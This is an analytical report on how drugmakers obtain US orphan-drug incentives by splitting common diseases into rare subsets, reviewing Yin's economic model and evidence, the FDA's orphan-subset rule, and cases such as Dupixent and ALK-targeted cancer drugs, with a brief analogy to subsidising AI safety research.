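# Splitting common diseases into orphan indications: how best-selling drugs capture rare-disease incentives, and what that implies for AI safety subsidies

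## The Orphan Drug Act and its 200,000-patient limit

The Orphan Drug Act, a 1983 US law, gives companies tax credits, fee relief and a temporary monopoly for developing drugs for rare diseases. Since 1984, a disease has counted as rare if it affects fewer than 200,000 Americans. Congress wrote the law for drugs that nobody could sell at a profit, but some drugs that now have orphan status sell extremely well.

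Dupixent (dupilumab), an injected antibody from Regeneron and Sanofi that reduces one type of inflammation, is one of these. Regeneron (2026) reported that its worldwide sales reached $17.8 billion in 2025. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in June 2025 for bullous pemphigoid, a disease that causes painful, itching blisters, mostly in elderly people. According to Regeneron's *Dupixent® (dupilumab) Approved in the U.S. as the Only Targeted Medicine* (2025), about 27,000 American adults have a form of the disease that steroids fail to control, and the drug held orphan status for that use. More than a million people worldwide were already taking Dupixent for eczema, asthma, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and other conditions, so bullous pemphigoid can supply only a small part of its revenue.

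The companies broke no rule, because a company may seek orphan status for a new use of a drug it already sells. They also ran a trial in a disease with few treatments. It is much harder to know whether they would have run it without the reward. A government that subsidised AI safety research would face the same difficulty, since AI developers already do some of that work for commercial reasons.

### Why companies neglected rare diseases

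*The Orphan Drug Act at 35* (Bagley, Berger and colleagues, 2019) explains that developing a drug costs roughly the same whether many people or few will take it. Trials in rare diseases can cost more because patients are hard to find. A project with a fixed development cost F pays only if n × m is greater than F, where n is the number of patients and m is the profit the company expects to earn on each patient over the drug's commercial life. A drug for very few patients therefore has to earn a very large profit on each one.

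F went up sharply in 1962, when Congress responded to the thalidomide disaster by requiring companies to prove in rigorous trials that a drug was safe and effective. According to *Orphans in the Market* (Mikami 2017), when the FDA asked companies to either file formal notices for the drugs they were already testing or withdraw them, they withdrew a quarter. A physician at a 1963 conference guessed that most of these had "low commercial priority". Companies had previously supplied some medicines at a loss, as a public service, and the new costs put that practice at risk. Doctors and pharmacists began to call the abandoned medicines orphans.

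For patients, this could mean losing a drug that worked. Abbey Meyers's son, who had Tourette syndrome, was improving on a trial drug, pimozide, when McNeil Laboratories stopped producing it because it had failed against schizophrenia, a much larger market (Grant, *The Orphan Drug Act Turns 25*). Melvin Van Woert, a New York researcher, had an effective treatment for a rare neurological symptom but had to prepare it in his own laboratory because no company would make it (Mikami).

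By the usual count, companies brought only ten drugs for rare diseases to market in the decade before 1983. Kesselheim (2010), in *Innovation and the Orphan Drug Act, 1983-2009*, gives 34 drugs approved between 1967 and 1983 that would have qualified under the Act, and *Incentives for orphan drug research and development in the United States* cites an estimate of 58 for the same years. These counts are probably higher partly because they cover a longer period and apply the Act's definition retroactively. Even the highest comes to fewer than four drugs a year, whereas the FDA approved 274 from 2006 to 2015, by the count that Bagley and colleagues cite.

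### From unprofitability to a head count

The first orphan drug bill, in 1980, aimed mainly to get existing treatments to patients. Testimony from patient groups widened that aim, because many patients had no treatment at all. Representative Henry Waxman, who wrote the bill that became law, treated the problem as a market failure that financial incentives could correct. The drug industry at first blamed excessive FDA regulation and wanted faster approval for all drugs. According to Mikami, it gave in when makers of generic drugs set up their own institute for orphan drugs and threatened to take the credit.

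The Orphan Drug Act, which President Reagan signed in January 1983, originally defined a rare disease as one that occurred so infrequently that there was "no reasonable expectation" of recovering a drug's cost from American sales. The FDA found that it could not apply this test because companies did not normally tell it what a drug had cost to develop or what they would charge for it. Kesselheim adds that companies were wary of showing the government their internal projections.

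Marion Finkel, the first head of the FDA's orphan drug office, suggested counting patients, with a cut-off of 100,000. Meyers, by then representing a coalition of rare-disease groups, took Finkel aside during a meeting break and asked for 200,000, because the lower figure would have excluded Tourette syndrome, multiple sclerosis and narcolepsy. Congress adopted 200,000 in 1984. *The Orphan Drug Act* (2001), a review by the health department's Office of Inspector General, calls the figure "an arbitrary ceiling".

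Companies can still use the unprofitability test for a disease above the limit, but they hardly ever do. *The Rarely Used “Cost Recovery” Path to Orphan Drug Designation and Approval* (Karst, 2009) lists the FDA's requirements, which include every development cost, a forecast of seven years of American revenue, an independent accountant's report, and access to the company's books on request. Of more than 325 orphan drugs on the market at the time, Karst knew of three that had qualified through this test. Two were the opioid-dependence treatments Subutex and Suboxone. The FDA rejected their maker's claim that they met the patient limit but accepted its case that they would be unprofitable. The third was Evista, for reducing the risk of breast cancer.

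The 1983 test covered all three quantities in the inequality above, while the 1984 test covers only n. *What Is the Purpose of the Orphan Drug Act?* (Herder, 2017) describes the change as a move from requiring evidence that a drug was commercially unviable to assuming it. The assumption fails when m is large. Herder notes that companies routinely charge $100,000 to $200,000 per patient per year for orphan drugs, so that 5,000 to 10,000 patients, or 2.5% to 5% of the legal limit, bring in $1 billion a year.

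Human growth hormone was an early example of this gap. Genentech and Eli Lilly began developing it in the late 1970s, before the Act existed, and applied for orphan status only after Congress extended exclusivity to patentable drugs in 1985. Meyers told a congressional hearing in 1990 that this was a clear abuse, since the companies would have developed the drug anyway. Economists call a product inframarginal if it would have reached the market without the subsidy.

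I would not conclude from this that Congress chose badly in 1984.

Companies barely responded to the original incentives, and Yin (2006), in *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization?*, reports that observers blamed the cost and difficulty of proving that a drug would be unprofitable. Epidemiologists can estimate a patient count without seeing a company's accounts. The fixed limit has also become stricter in one respect, because the US population has grown by more than 90 million since 1984 and 200,000 patients are now a smaller share of it.

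### Designation, approval and the rewards

A company first asks the FDA for orphan designation, which qualifies a drug for the incentives as a treatment for a given disease. The FDA's orphan office checks the patient count and looks for a medically plausible reason to think the drug might help. Later, the company asks for approval to sell the drug for that use. The FDA's review centres then judge whether the drug is safe and effective, and the orphan office has no formal role in that decision.

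Most designated drugs are never approved. Kesselheim counted 2,112 designations from 1983 to 2009, of which 347 had led to approval by the end of that period. A company can receive some of the financial rewards while developing a designated drug, but others only if the drug is approved. The fee in the table comes from FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*.

| Reward | Present value | When the company earns it |
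|---|---|---|
| Tax credit | 25% of clinical trial costs (50% until the end of 2017) | On trial spending after designation |
| Research grants | Varies by award; the whole programme was worth about $12.5 million in fiscal 2001 | During trials, if the FDA selects the project |
| Exemption from the application fee | $4,600,753 in fiscal 2027, for an application with clinical data | On applying for approval |
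| Orphan exclusivity | Seven years without a competing version of the same drug for the protected use | On approval |

The tax credit is the largest direct cost to the government. Bagley and colleagues cite a Treasury estimate of $2.3 billion in credits for 2017, the last year of the 50% rate. A company that spends $100 million on a trial can now claim $25 million, whether or not the drug works.

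The fee exemption is small compared with the cost of developing a drug, and a company loses it if the same application also covers a common disease. But a company that adds a use to a drug already on the market files a supplement, which has no application fee.

Companies told the Inspector General's staff in 2001 that exclusivity was the most important incentive, especially for small firms trying to raise capital. Yin, however, considers it of little benefit to drugs with patents, which give broader protection. Patent data support Yin's view for recent drugs. According to figures in Bagley and colleagues, exclusivity outlasted every patent for half of the orphan drugs approved from 1985 to 1994, but for only 18% of those approved from 2005 to 2014. But some of the later patents may be weak, and exclusivity is most valuable when a competitor could defeat or avoid the patent.

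Dupixent already had its orphan designation for bullous pemphigoid when Regeneron announced the trial results in September 2024, in *Dupixent® (dupilumab) First and Only Biologic*. In the trial, 53 patients received Dupixent and 53 received a placebo, alongside steroids that doctors gradually withdrew. In February 2025, Regeneron announced in *Dupixent® (dupilumab) sBLA Accepted for FDA Priority Review* that the FDA had agreed to review its application to supplement the drug's existing licence. The FDA approved the application in June.

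The September announcement reported lasting remission at five times the placebo rate. The updated analysis on the approved label shows 18.3% against 6.1%, or three times the placebo rate, and the confidence interval for the difference just includes zero. The effect on itch was clearer, at 38.3% against 10.5%. Approval of a designated use normally starts seven years of market exclusivity, which here would run until June 2032.

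### What exclusivity protects

The FDA approves a drug for particular indications, which are specific uses in specific groups of patients, and the company must support each one with its own evidence. Orphan exclusivity applies to the orphan indication, although the FDA and a federal appeals court have disagreed about how far beyond that indication it extends. It does not stop generic competition for the drug's other uses, as IQVIA's *Orphan Drugs in the United States* (2022) points out. If Dupixent's patents expired, exclusivity for bullous pemphigoid would not keep a rival version out of the eczema market.

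Doctors, however, may legally prescribe a drug for uses that are not on its label, though companies may not freely promote this off-label use. A company can therefore count a small group of patients for the FDA, win approval for that group, and still sell the drug to a larger one. Off-label prescribing can also hurt the company, since a doctor can give a rare-disease patient a generic version that the FDA has approved only for a common disease.

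### Splitting, serial designation and high prices

Critics of the Act often conflate disease splitting with other complaints. Splitting means defining a patient group within a common disease narrowly enough to fall under 200,000. The group might share a biomarker, a measurable trait such as a gene mutation in a tumour. The FDA accepts such a group only if some property of the drug makes it unsuitable for the disease's other patients. Critics call the practice "salami slicing", a term the president of a rival company applied to Amgen's anaemia drug erythropoietin at the 1990 hearing. Amgen had obtained orphan status for one narrow condition when people already knew that the drug could help in others.

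Serial designation means collecting separate orphan designations for one drug, which doesn't require splitting a disease. Novartis's cancer drug imatinib (Gleevec) had seven orphan approvals by the end of 2006, for diseases including chronic myelogenous leukaemia and a rare stomach and bowel tumour. A partial orphan drug, such as Dupixent, has at least one rare use and one common use. KFF Health News' *The Orphan Drug Machine* counted more than 70 orphan drugs that the FDA had first approved for the mass market.

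Drugs can be expensive without either practice. Alglucerase treats Gaucher disease, an inherited enzyme deficiency that is rare by any definition, and in 2001 it could cost more than $300,000 a year.

These cases need different remedies. A stricter FDA test for patient subgroups might have stopped Amgen, but it would not have changed the price of alglucerase. It would not have affected Dupixent either, because bullous pemphigoid is a rare disease in its own right.

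## When splitting a common disease pays, and how much of it occurred

A company that splits a disease loses some sales, because it cannot freely promote the drug for off-label use and insurers may decline to pay for it. Splitting pays only if the orphan rewards are worth more than the lost sales. Yin, an economist then at the University of Chicago, modeled this trade-off in 2006 and tested the model on clinical trials that companies began between 1981 and 1994.

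Yin illustrates the idea with Spheramine, a drug that Titan Pharmaceuticals was developing for Parkinson's disease. Parkinson's is too common to qualify as a rare disease, but fewer than 200,000 Americans have it in its late stages, and the FDA granted Spheramine orphan status for that group. Titan may have known that the drug would help patients at every stage. If so, it could claim the tax credit for a late-stage trial and then sell the drug off-label to patients at earlier stages. Yin offers no evidence that Titan knew this. A company might also test a drug in late-stage patients because they need it most, and its application to the FDA could look the same.

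Yin uses the term "balkanization" for carving a small group out of the patients a drug could treat in order to collect rare-disease incentives. This report calls it "artificial splitting". A drug may instead suit only the smaller group, and Yin spends most of the paper trying to distinguish the two cases.

### The trade-off as an inequality

Suppose that Q patients would take a drug at price P, that supplying each of them costs c, and that developing the drug costs F. A company that seeks approval for all Q patients earns

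PQ − cQ − F.

If it seeks approval for only 200,000 of them, it still earns the full price on those. From the rest it earns a fraction λ (lambda) of normal revenue, because it has to rely on doctors hearing about the drug and prescribing it off-label. The government, meanwhile, pays a share s of the development cost. The company now earns

200,000P + λP(Q − 200,000) − cQ − (1 − s)F.

This is Yin's equation for the profit from splitting, except that Yin sets s at one half. Yin also assumes that rival companies keep entering a market until none of them earns more than its costs, so that (P − c)Q = F for a drug with a full label. Putting that into the second expression cancels most of the terms. What remains is positive, and splitting pays, when

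sF > (1 − λ)P(Q − 200,000).

The left side is the subsidy and the right side is the off-label revenue the company loses. Subtracting the first profit from the second gives the same rule, so the rule also holds for a company that already made a large profit. The company would choose a group as close to 200,000 as it could get, because a smaller group would earn the same subsidy and leave more patients off-label.

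Take an invented drug with 600,000 potential patients, a price of $1,000 per patient and a supply cost of $100 per patient. Under the zero-profit condition, its development cost is $900 × 600,000, or $540 million. Splitting moves 400,000 patients off-label, who would have brought in $400 million at full revenue. If the government pays half of the development cost, the company receives $270 million, so it gains if it keeps more than 32.5% of that $400 million. If the government pays a quarter, the company has to keep more than 66.25% to gain.

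The real credit is smaller than this because it covers only clinical trial costs, which Yin puts at about two-thirds of the total. The table shows the difference this makes for the same drug.

| Credit rate | Costs it covers | Subsidy | Splitting pays if λ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | All development | $270 million | 0.325 |
| 25% | All development | $135 million | 0.6625 |
| 50% | Trials only | $180 million | 0.55 |
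| 25% | Trials only | $90 million | 0.775 |

On these numbers, the cut in the credit at the end of 2017 made splitting much less attractive. For splitting to pay, a company once had to keep just over half of its off-label revenue; it would now have to keep more than three-quarters.

Whether splitting pays also depends on how many people have the disease. With the same price and development cost, λ at 0.4, and the government paying half of all development costs, splitting pays in a disease with up to 650,000 patients. With a million patients, the company would give up $480 million in sales to gain $270 million. Yin's model therefore predicts artificial splitting in diseases a little above the limit, little of it in very common diseases, and none in diseases that are already rare. But if a drug sells as well off-label as on-label (λ = 1), splitting pays however common the disease is, and the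 Act becomes a subsidy for drug trials in general.

The model leaves out orphan exclusivity, which Yin thought of little use to patented drugs. This matters more for the years Yin studied than it would now, because exclusivity outlasted patents far more often then, according to patent figures from Bagley and colleagues. For drugs whose exclusivity outlasted their patents, the reward was larger than sF. Exclusivity could also have shielded off-label sales, since a generic manufacturer needs at least one approved use that exclusivity does not protect. The model also assumes that a drug sells for the same price under a narrow label as under a broad one. A company that could charge more for an orphan drug would have a further reason to split.

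### Diseases that outgrew the limit

To find out which patient groups were new, Yin started from a list of 1,177 uncommon diseases that the National Organization for Rare Disorders, an advocacy organization, published soon after the Act. Of these, 1,023 stayed below 200,000 patients throughout the study and 148 stayed above. Yin used trade directories of drugs in development to find when a company first tested a drug in each disease, or in some part of it that would qualify for orphan status, such as an advanced stage, a particular subtype, or patients whom standard treatment had failed.

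A sample page from 1988 lists erythropoietin, the drug behind the "salami slicing" complaint at the 1990 hearing. Johnson & Johnson was testing it for anaemia in general and for anaemia in two orphan groups, premature babies and AIDS patients whose anaemia was associated with the drug AZT. Yin counted both groups as qualifying subdivisions.

By June 2003 the FDA had granted 1,228 orphan designations, and 286 of them, just under a quarter, were for parts of non-rare diseases. That number alone cannot show how many of these subdivisions were artificial.

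The most direct evidence comes from six diseases that passed 200,000 patients during the study. One was multiple sclerosis, which Meyers had wanted the higher limit to include. The others were HIV/AIDS, end-stage kidney disease, Sjögren syndrome, interstitial cystitis and Paget's disease of bone. While a disease is still under the limit, a company can claim the credit for a trial in any of its patients, so it has no reason to split the disease. After that, only a trial in a smaller group of those patients qualifies.

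Companies seem to have responded as the model predicts. After a disease lost its orphan status, new trials for the disease as a whole fell by about 30%, while new trials for qualifying subdivisions rose by 285%, both relative to diseases that had between 100,000 and 200,000 patients and stayed rare. Better targeting is an unlikely explanation, because researchers had no particular reason to discover new subtypes just as the FDA stopped designating drugs for the whole disease.

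We can be much less confident in the precise figures than in the direction. Yin's statistical method drops any disease in which nobody ran a subdivision trial, so the 285% rests on three diseases. Its standard error is consistent with anything from about 70% to 750%, and standard errors are unreliable with so few diseases. The results also depend on the comparison group. When Yin used all rare diseases instead of the larger ones, subdivision trials still rose significantly, by about 128%, but the fall in whole-disease trials almost disappeared.

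### Moderately common and very common diseases

Yin also studied diseases that had always been above the limit. If companies split diseases to collect the credit, they should do so more often in diseases with 200,000 to 500,000 patients than in more common ones, where they have more off-label revenue to lose. Yin found that after the Act, trials for qualifying subdivisions rose 462% more in the less common diseases. The gap was statistically insignificant from 1987 to 1989 and widest from 1990 onwards.

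Yin set the cut-off at 500,000 after plotting the data and seeing that the share of trials devoted to subdivisions peaked near there. Choosing a cut-off this way makes it easier to find a difference between the two sides.

Moderately common diseases might also contain more qualifying groups even if companies never invented one, as someone pointed out at one of Yin's seminars. If 30% of the people with a disease share a real biological trait, that group numbers 120,000 and qualifies when 400,000 people have the disease, but numbers 300,000 and doesn't qualify when a million do. Yin replied that rare groups should be easier to find in a very common disease, which would push the result the other way. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure it, and I don't think it fully answers the objection. A company that responds to the credit by studying a real subgroup would look much the same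 in these data as one that invents a subgroup.

The model also predicts more splitting in common diseases than in rare ones, because a rare disease qualifies without being split. Yin found no significant difference. In the closest comparison, which left out the rarest diseases, the estimate was positive but had a p-value of 0.73, so chance alone would often produce a difference that large. In the full sample, the estimate turned negative after 1990.

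The timing of the trials gives Yin's reading somewhat better support. In common diseases, trials for qualifying subdivisions rose from two in 1983 to seven in 1984, the year the 200,000 limit took effect, and reached 21 by 1989. In rare diseases, they stayed at four or fewer a year through 1989, then jumped to 14 in 1990. Yin infers that researchers needed several years to identify real subtypes, whereas a company could redraw a label at once. This is reasonable, though the early increase was only a handful of trials a year.

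### Prescriptions and novelty

Artificial splitting is worthwhile only if doctors prescribe the drug to patients outside the approved group. Yin tested this with a 2002 national survey of doctor visits, comparing 240 orphan drugs and adjusting for the size of each drug's approved population and its year of approval. Doctors prescribed drugs approved for subdivisions of common diseases 3.19 times as often as other orphan drugs. Yin reports this as 319% more often, but a ratio of 3.19 means 219% more.

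This fits the model well, with two reservations. The survey recorded no prescriptions for 142 of the 240 drugs, so the result depends on a fairly small number of products. Yin could also count only total prescriptions, because the survey often described the patient's illness too loosely to separate approved from off-label use. If the FDA had also approved one of these drugs for a common disease, prescriptions for that disease would have raised its total without any off-label selling. Still, the government can observe sales after the fact, so Yin suggested making companies repay part of the credit when off-label sales grow large.

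Drugs for subdivisions of common diseases were also less novel than drugs for long-recognised rare diseases. They were about 33 percentage points less likely to be new molecules and about 22 points less likely to have received priority review, which the FDA gives to drugs that might be much better than existing treatments. Drugs for subdivisions of rare diseases showed no such gap.

No prediction about novelty follows from the model, so this is supporting evidence at most. The FDA gave modified versions of old molecules priority less often than other drugs. If companies had modified them to help patients who cannot tolerate the originals, which would be good targeting, one would expect the FDA to have given them priority at least as often.

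### From trials to a share of the Act's effect

Yin estimated that the Act had induced about 269 new clinical trials by 1994, about 154 for long-recognised rare diseases and 115 for subdivisions. The estimate for each group is the proportional rise in trials multiplied by the number of trials per disease before the Act, the number of diseases and the number of years.

Yin classified 67 of those 115 trials as artificial splitting, or 25% of all the trials the Act induced. About 39 were in diseases with 200,000 to 500,000 patients, and 28 were in the six diseases whose patient numbers had grown past the limit. The other 48 were for subsets of already rare diseases, which a company had nothing to gain by splitting, so Yin treated them as real improvements in targeting.

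The paper calls 25% a minimum because it counts no artificial splitting in diseases with more than 500,000 patients. But it also counts every extra subdivision trial in the smaller common diseases as artificial, and some of those groups were surely real. These errors push the estimate in opposite directions, so I would treat 25% as a rough central estimate.

Relabelling is a narrower category, covering only trials that companies would have run for the whole disease without the Act. To estimate it, Yin checked whether the new subdivision trials had replaced whole-disease trials. In the diseases with 200,000 to 500,000 patients, whole-disease trials did not fall measurably, so Yin counted no relabelling there. In the six diseases that outgrew the limit, Yin calculated that companies ran about 30 fewer whole-disease trials, enough for all 28 subdivision trials to be replacements. Those 28 make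 up 10% of the 269.

Yin calls this 10% a lower bound too, because the comparison with very common diseases could have hidden a fall in whole-disease trials. But the calculation for the six diseases has two problems that both make the figure too high.

One is an arithmetic error. The regression result corresponds to a 28% fall in whole-disease trials, but Yin calculated the number of lost trials as if the change had been 39%. The correct figure gives about 22 fewer trials and puts relabelling at 8%.

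The other, more basic problem is that Yin elsewhere uses the same fall in whole-disease trials as evidence that the credit had been paying for real research, which stopped when the credit did. Trials that simply stopped were not relabelled. Because the method matches as many lost trials as possible to new ones, it gives an upper limit on relabelling in those six diseases.

Yin regards the remaining 15% or so of the induced trials as artificial splitting but also as new research, because companies would not have run them without the Act. Yin argues that they should not have received the subsidy, because the drugs had large markets. This is a judgement about what the Act is for, and the government did at least get a new trial for its money. With relabelling, it paid for a trial that would have happened anyway, which Yin calls "pure waste". Patients may also lose out from splitting, because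 a trial that would have covered the whole disease now covers part of it, and doctors treating the remaining patients have to rely on less formal evidence.

Yin also applied the 25% to the 240 orphan drugs then approved, and concluded that about 60 came from artificial splitting and another 60 from better targeting. This step is shakier than the rest because it assumes that the Act was responsible for all 240, when human growth hormone, for example, was already in development before the Act.

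All of these figures come from Yin's 2006 working paper, which later became two journal articles. *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation* (Yin 2008) covers long-recognised rare diseases. Like the working paper, it concludes that the Act produced a lasting rise in trials for the more common of these diseases, but only a limited addition to the stock of drugs for the rarest. *R&D policy, agency costs and innovation in personalized medicine* (Yin 2009) covers splitting. According to *R&D and market size* (Gamba, Magazzini and Pertile 2019), it finds that "as much as 10%" of innovations for orphan diseases would have been developed without the Act. That means at most 10%, whereas the working paper said at least 10%. The more cautious wording seems right to me, given the problems with the calculation.

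The trial data stop in 1994, and the incentives have changed since then. The smaller tax credit has made splitting less profitable, while biomarkers have made small groups of patients easier to define. Gamba and colleagues found that designations have grown far more for the less rare orphan diseases than for the rarest. The gap between the least rare and rarest groups was 5.6 times as large after 2008 as in 1983. Splitting would add to that pattern, but so would a preference among companies for larger rare-disease markets.

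## The FDA's test for a rare subset of a common disease

When a company seeks orphan designation for only some of the patients with a common disease, the FDA first asks whether those patients have a distinct disease. If they do, the company only has to show that there are fewer than 200,000 of them. If they have one form or stage of a more common disease, the FDA asks whether some property of the drug would make it inappropriate for everyone else with that disease. If so, the group is an orphan subset, and the drug qualifies as long as the group is under the same limit.

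The FDA uses the second question to prevent artificial splitting. In Yin's model, a company gains by splitting a disease when it can still sell the drug off-label to the patients it left out. If the drug is unsuitable for those patients, the company should make few such sales.

### Distinct disease or part of a common one

FDA's *Orphan Drug Regulations* (2013), which set out the current test, use pneumonia as an example. People with cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that fills the lungs with thick mucus, often develop pneumonia. The FDA treats their pneumonia as a different disease from the kind people ordinarily catch outside hospital. A company with an antibiotic for cystic fibrosis patients therefore has to count only those patients. It can obtain orphan designation without explaining why other people with pneumonia shouldn't take the drug, even if the drug would help them too.

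The FDA considers stage 1 breast cancer, when the tumour is small and has barely spread, to be the same disease as stage 4, when the cancer has reached distant organs. More than 200,000 Americans have breast cancer, so a company with a drug for stage 4 has to show why only those patients should take it. If the drug would also work at stage 1 with tolerable side effects, the company fails the test, however few stage 4 patients there are. It might pass if the drug was too toxic for women whom surgery could probably cure, but acceptable for women with few other options.

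To decide whether a disease is distinct, the FDA looks at how it arises, how it progresses, the patient's prognosis and its resistance to treatment, considered together and in relation to the particular drug. These factors do not fully explain the two cases. Stage 4 breast cancer differs greatly from stage 1 in its prognosis and resistance to treatment, though both begin in the same way. The FDA has to use judgement, and it acknowledges that its view of what is distinct may change as the science does.

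A company has good reason to argue that a condition is a distinct disease, because it then avoids the question about other patients. The FDA also counts each disease separately, so the same drug could earn three designations, one each for ovarian cancer, multiple myeloma and Kaposi's sarcoma, even if the three together affected more than 200,000 people.

### How companies read "medically plausible"

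The FDA's first detailed orphan drug regulations, in 1992, required a company to show that its subset was "medically plausible" but did not define the phrase. *FDA Proposes to Clarify and Update Orphan Drug Regulations* (Karst, 2011) quotes the FDA's explanation at the time, in which the agency declined to give examples and called the concept "a matter of judgment".

Many companies took the phrase to cover any group of patients that a doctor could recognise. The FDA described some of their requests when it proposed new wording in the Federal Register (2011). Some companies had requested designation for one stage or grade of a cancer (the grade describes how abnormal the tumour cells look). They gave no plausible reason why patients at other stages or grades could not safely take the drug. Others had requested it for just the patients eligible for their own clinical trial.

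In 2010, the FDA received 324 requests for designation and refused or suspended 124 of them. In 79 of those (64%, or 24% of all requests), the company had not identified an acceptable subset.

The FDA attributed these failures to confusion about the wording. But a request also cost companies little compared with what they could gain. The FDA estimated that each one took about 150 hours of staff time, costing about $6,900. In 2010, the tax credit still covered half of clinical trial costs, so a company planning a $100 million trial stood to gain $50 million. On those figures, even a weak argument was worth making if it had a one in 7,000 chance of success.

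The FDA worried that a company could win a series of narrow approvals, collecting orphan rewards for each, until it had covered the whole of a common disease. In 2013 the agency replaced "medically plausible" in this part of the regulations with a definition of an orphan subset. Under that definition, the drug may be appropriate for patients in the subset, but its use in the rest of the patients with the disease must be "inappropriate owing to some property(ies) of the drug". The new wording applied to requests companies submitted from August 2013.

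The FDA maintained that it had always applied the same test. The Biotechnology Industry Organization, a trade association, called the proposal "an altogether different standard" (BIO 2012), and Herder also describes the 2013 rule as more demanding. The 2010 figures support the FDA's account, since it was already turning back a quarter of all requests over their choice of subset, but they do not show how strictly it judged the requests it granted.

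### What counts as a property of the drug

The FDA lists several arguments that can support an orphan subset and several that cannot.

| Basis for the subset | Sufficient? | Example or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Yes | A highly toxic drug may suit only patients who cannot tolerate safer drugs, or for whom safer drugs have failed |
| Mechanism of action | Yes | An antibody that attaches to one molecule on the surface of tumour cells suits only tumours that carry the molecule |
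| Earlier clinical results | Yes | If trials show no significant activity in high-grade tumours, patients with low-grade tumours may form a subset |
| Trial entry criteria | No | Patients who do not meet them might still benefit |
| The company's plans | No | A decision to study one group does not make the drug unsuitable for others |
| Disease stage or grade alone | No | The drug might also work at other stages or grades |
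| Price | No | A high price can make wider use unlikely without making it medically inappropriate |

A company controls its trial criteria, its plans and its price. If the FDA accepted any of these as grounds for defining a subset, the company could adjust it until the number of patients fell below 200,000. For example, it could turn almost any drug into an orphan drug by charging more than most patients could afford.

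Low-grade tumours appear on both sides of the table. A company fails the test if it only points out that its patients have low-grade tumours, but it may pass if trial results show that the drug does not work in high-grade tumours. The same group of patients can therefore be an orphan subset for one drug and not for another.

Yin's example, the Parkinson's treatment Spheramine, shows how much room for argument remains. Under the 2013 wording, Titan could not have relied on the small number of late-stage patients. But surgeons implanted Spheramine in the brain, so Titan could have argued that the operation was too risky for people whose symptoms tablets still controlled. The argument would have been reasonable even if Titan also hoped to sell the treatment more widely later.

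### Proving a negative

Fourteen organisations, mostly drug companies and their trade associations, commented on the FDA's proposal. Many objected that a company would have to prove a negative, namely that its drug would not help patients outside the subset.

Proving that a drug doesn't work outside the subset could be difficult. Suppose a company's drug has promising results in a disease with several forms, and 50,000 people have the form it was tested in while another 400,000 have other forms. The company would have to give the drug to some of the 400,000 without expecting them to benefit. BIO warned that such research might be more extensive than the trials needed to show that the drug was safe and effective in the intended group. It added that doctors can try any approved drug in new patients, so the FDA might refuse designation because of hypothetical uses.

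The FDA replied that companies did not need scientific proof. They could describe a medical or scientific reason for limiting the drug to the subset and show that the reason was sound. Karst notes that the FDA proposed giving companies one year to correct a deficient request, but expected to grant extensions to those that needed new data on their choice of subset, which could take several years to collect.

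However, the FDA disagreed when one organisation asked it to confirm that a subset could qualify whenever there was a reasonable basis for treating that group, even if the drug might also work in other patients. Without a requirement about the other patients, a company could split almost any disease, because it can usually give a good reason for treating the patients it has chosen.

One weakness of this lower standard of evidence is that a company decides which patients to study, and if it never tests the drug in the others, there may be little evidence that it would help them. The FDA partly guards against this by recommending that a company ask whether there is reason to think the drug would benefit the remaining patients and, "If not, why not?" The company therefore has to explain why the drug wouldn't help them, and can't just point to a lack of data. But it can request designation before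 it starts developing the drug, when any explanation may rest mainly on laboratory work.

### Why biomarker drugs pass

It is easiest to explain why a drug suits only a subset of patients when the drug targets a biomarker. Non-small cell lung cancer is the most common type of lung cancer, and about 5% of cases have a rearrangement in a gene called ALK. The altered gene produces a protein that makes the tumour grow, and drugs such as ceritinib and alectinib block that protein. Patients whose tumours lack the rearrangement have no good reason to take these drugs.

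The FDA's 2013 rule explicitly allows subsets of this kind, and BIO had asked for it to mention biomarkers. European regulators also accept some biomarker subsets, but according to *Use of biomarkers in the context of orphan medicines designation*, they look for a plausible link between the biomarker and the disease, and evidence that the drug would not work in other patients.

People disagree about whether defining a subset by a biomarker counts as splitting. Unlike a company that splits a disease artificially, the maker of an ALK drug gives up no sales, because the other lung cancer patients were never potential customers. Yin would call this better targeting.

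Critics also object that a company may have ample reason to develop a targeted cancer drug without the Act. The FDA's test concerns only who should take the drug, so a company can answer both of the test's questions honestly and still receive a subsidy it did not need.

### Thirteen drugs approved from 2009 to 2015

Kesselheim, Treasure and Joffe (2017) make this second objection in *Biomarker-Defined Subsets of Common Diseases*. They found that 84 of the 229 new drugs the FDA approved from 2009 to 2015 had orphan designation. They classified 13 of the 84 (15%) as drugs for biomarker-defined subsets of more common diseases, and 11 of those 13 were cancer drugs.

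The true number is probably lower. The two other drugs, ivacaftor and a combination of ivacaftor with lumacaftor, treat people with particular cystic fibrosis mutations, but only about 40,000 Americans have cystic fibrosis, so the whole disease is rare. Chronic myelogenous leukaemia is also rare as a whole. Ponatinib targets one mutation in it, but the FDA had already given Gleevec orphan approval for the disease. At most ten of the 84 drugs, or 12%, could therefore have come from splitting a disease above the limit.

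Kesselheim and colleagues argue that drugs like these need less help because companies can develop them quickly. For the 13 drugs, the median time from the first human trials to the application for approval was 4.6 years, compared with 6.9 years for non-orphan cancer drugs in a similar period. The main trials were fairly small, with a median of 225 patients receiving the drug.

Factors other than the biomarker could also explain this speed. All 13 drugs benefited from at least one of the FDA's programmes for speeding up development or review, and 12 benefited from at least two. Their main trials also used surrogate endpoints, such as the time before a tumour grew, which usually give results sooner than measuring how long patients live. A shorter development period probably means a lower cost, whatever the reason, but the study measured only time, so it cannot show how much money the companies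 saved.

#### Later uses

The study also reports that many of the drugs soon gained other uses. By January 2016, the FDA had approved about half of them for at least one more use. (The paper's text gives seven of 14 drugs, but its table lists 13 and marks six.) All eight cancer drugs in the study that were approved by the end of 2014 had at least one off-label use in national treatment guidelines, which insurers consult when deciding what to cover. The study did not measure how often doctors prescribed the drugs for these off-label uses.

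A later use does not necessarily mean that the original subset was artificial. For example, the guidelines support ceritinib in some soft tissue tumours that have an altered ALK gene. This expands the drug's market beyond the original subset, but it does not make the drug suitable for lung cancer patients without the alteration, who are the only patients relevant to the FDA's test.

Kesselheim and colleagues therefore suggest that the FDA could count everyone whose cancer has the relevant mutation, in any organ. This might make little difference to ALK drugs. ALK-positive cases make up 5% of non-small cell lung cancers, so they would reach 200,000 patients only if four million Americans had the disease, several times the actual number. The drugs would lose orphan status only if ALK alterations were also widespread in other cancers. The proposal would matter more for drugs that target a mutation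 found in several common cancers.

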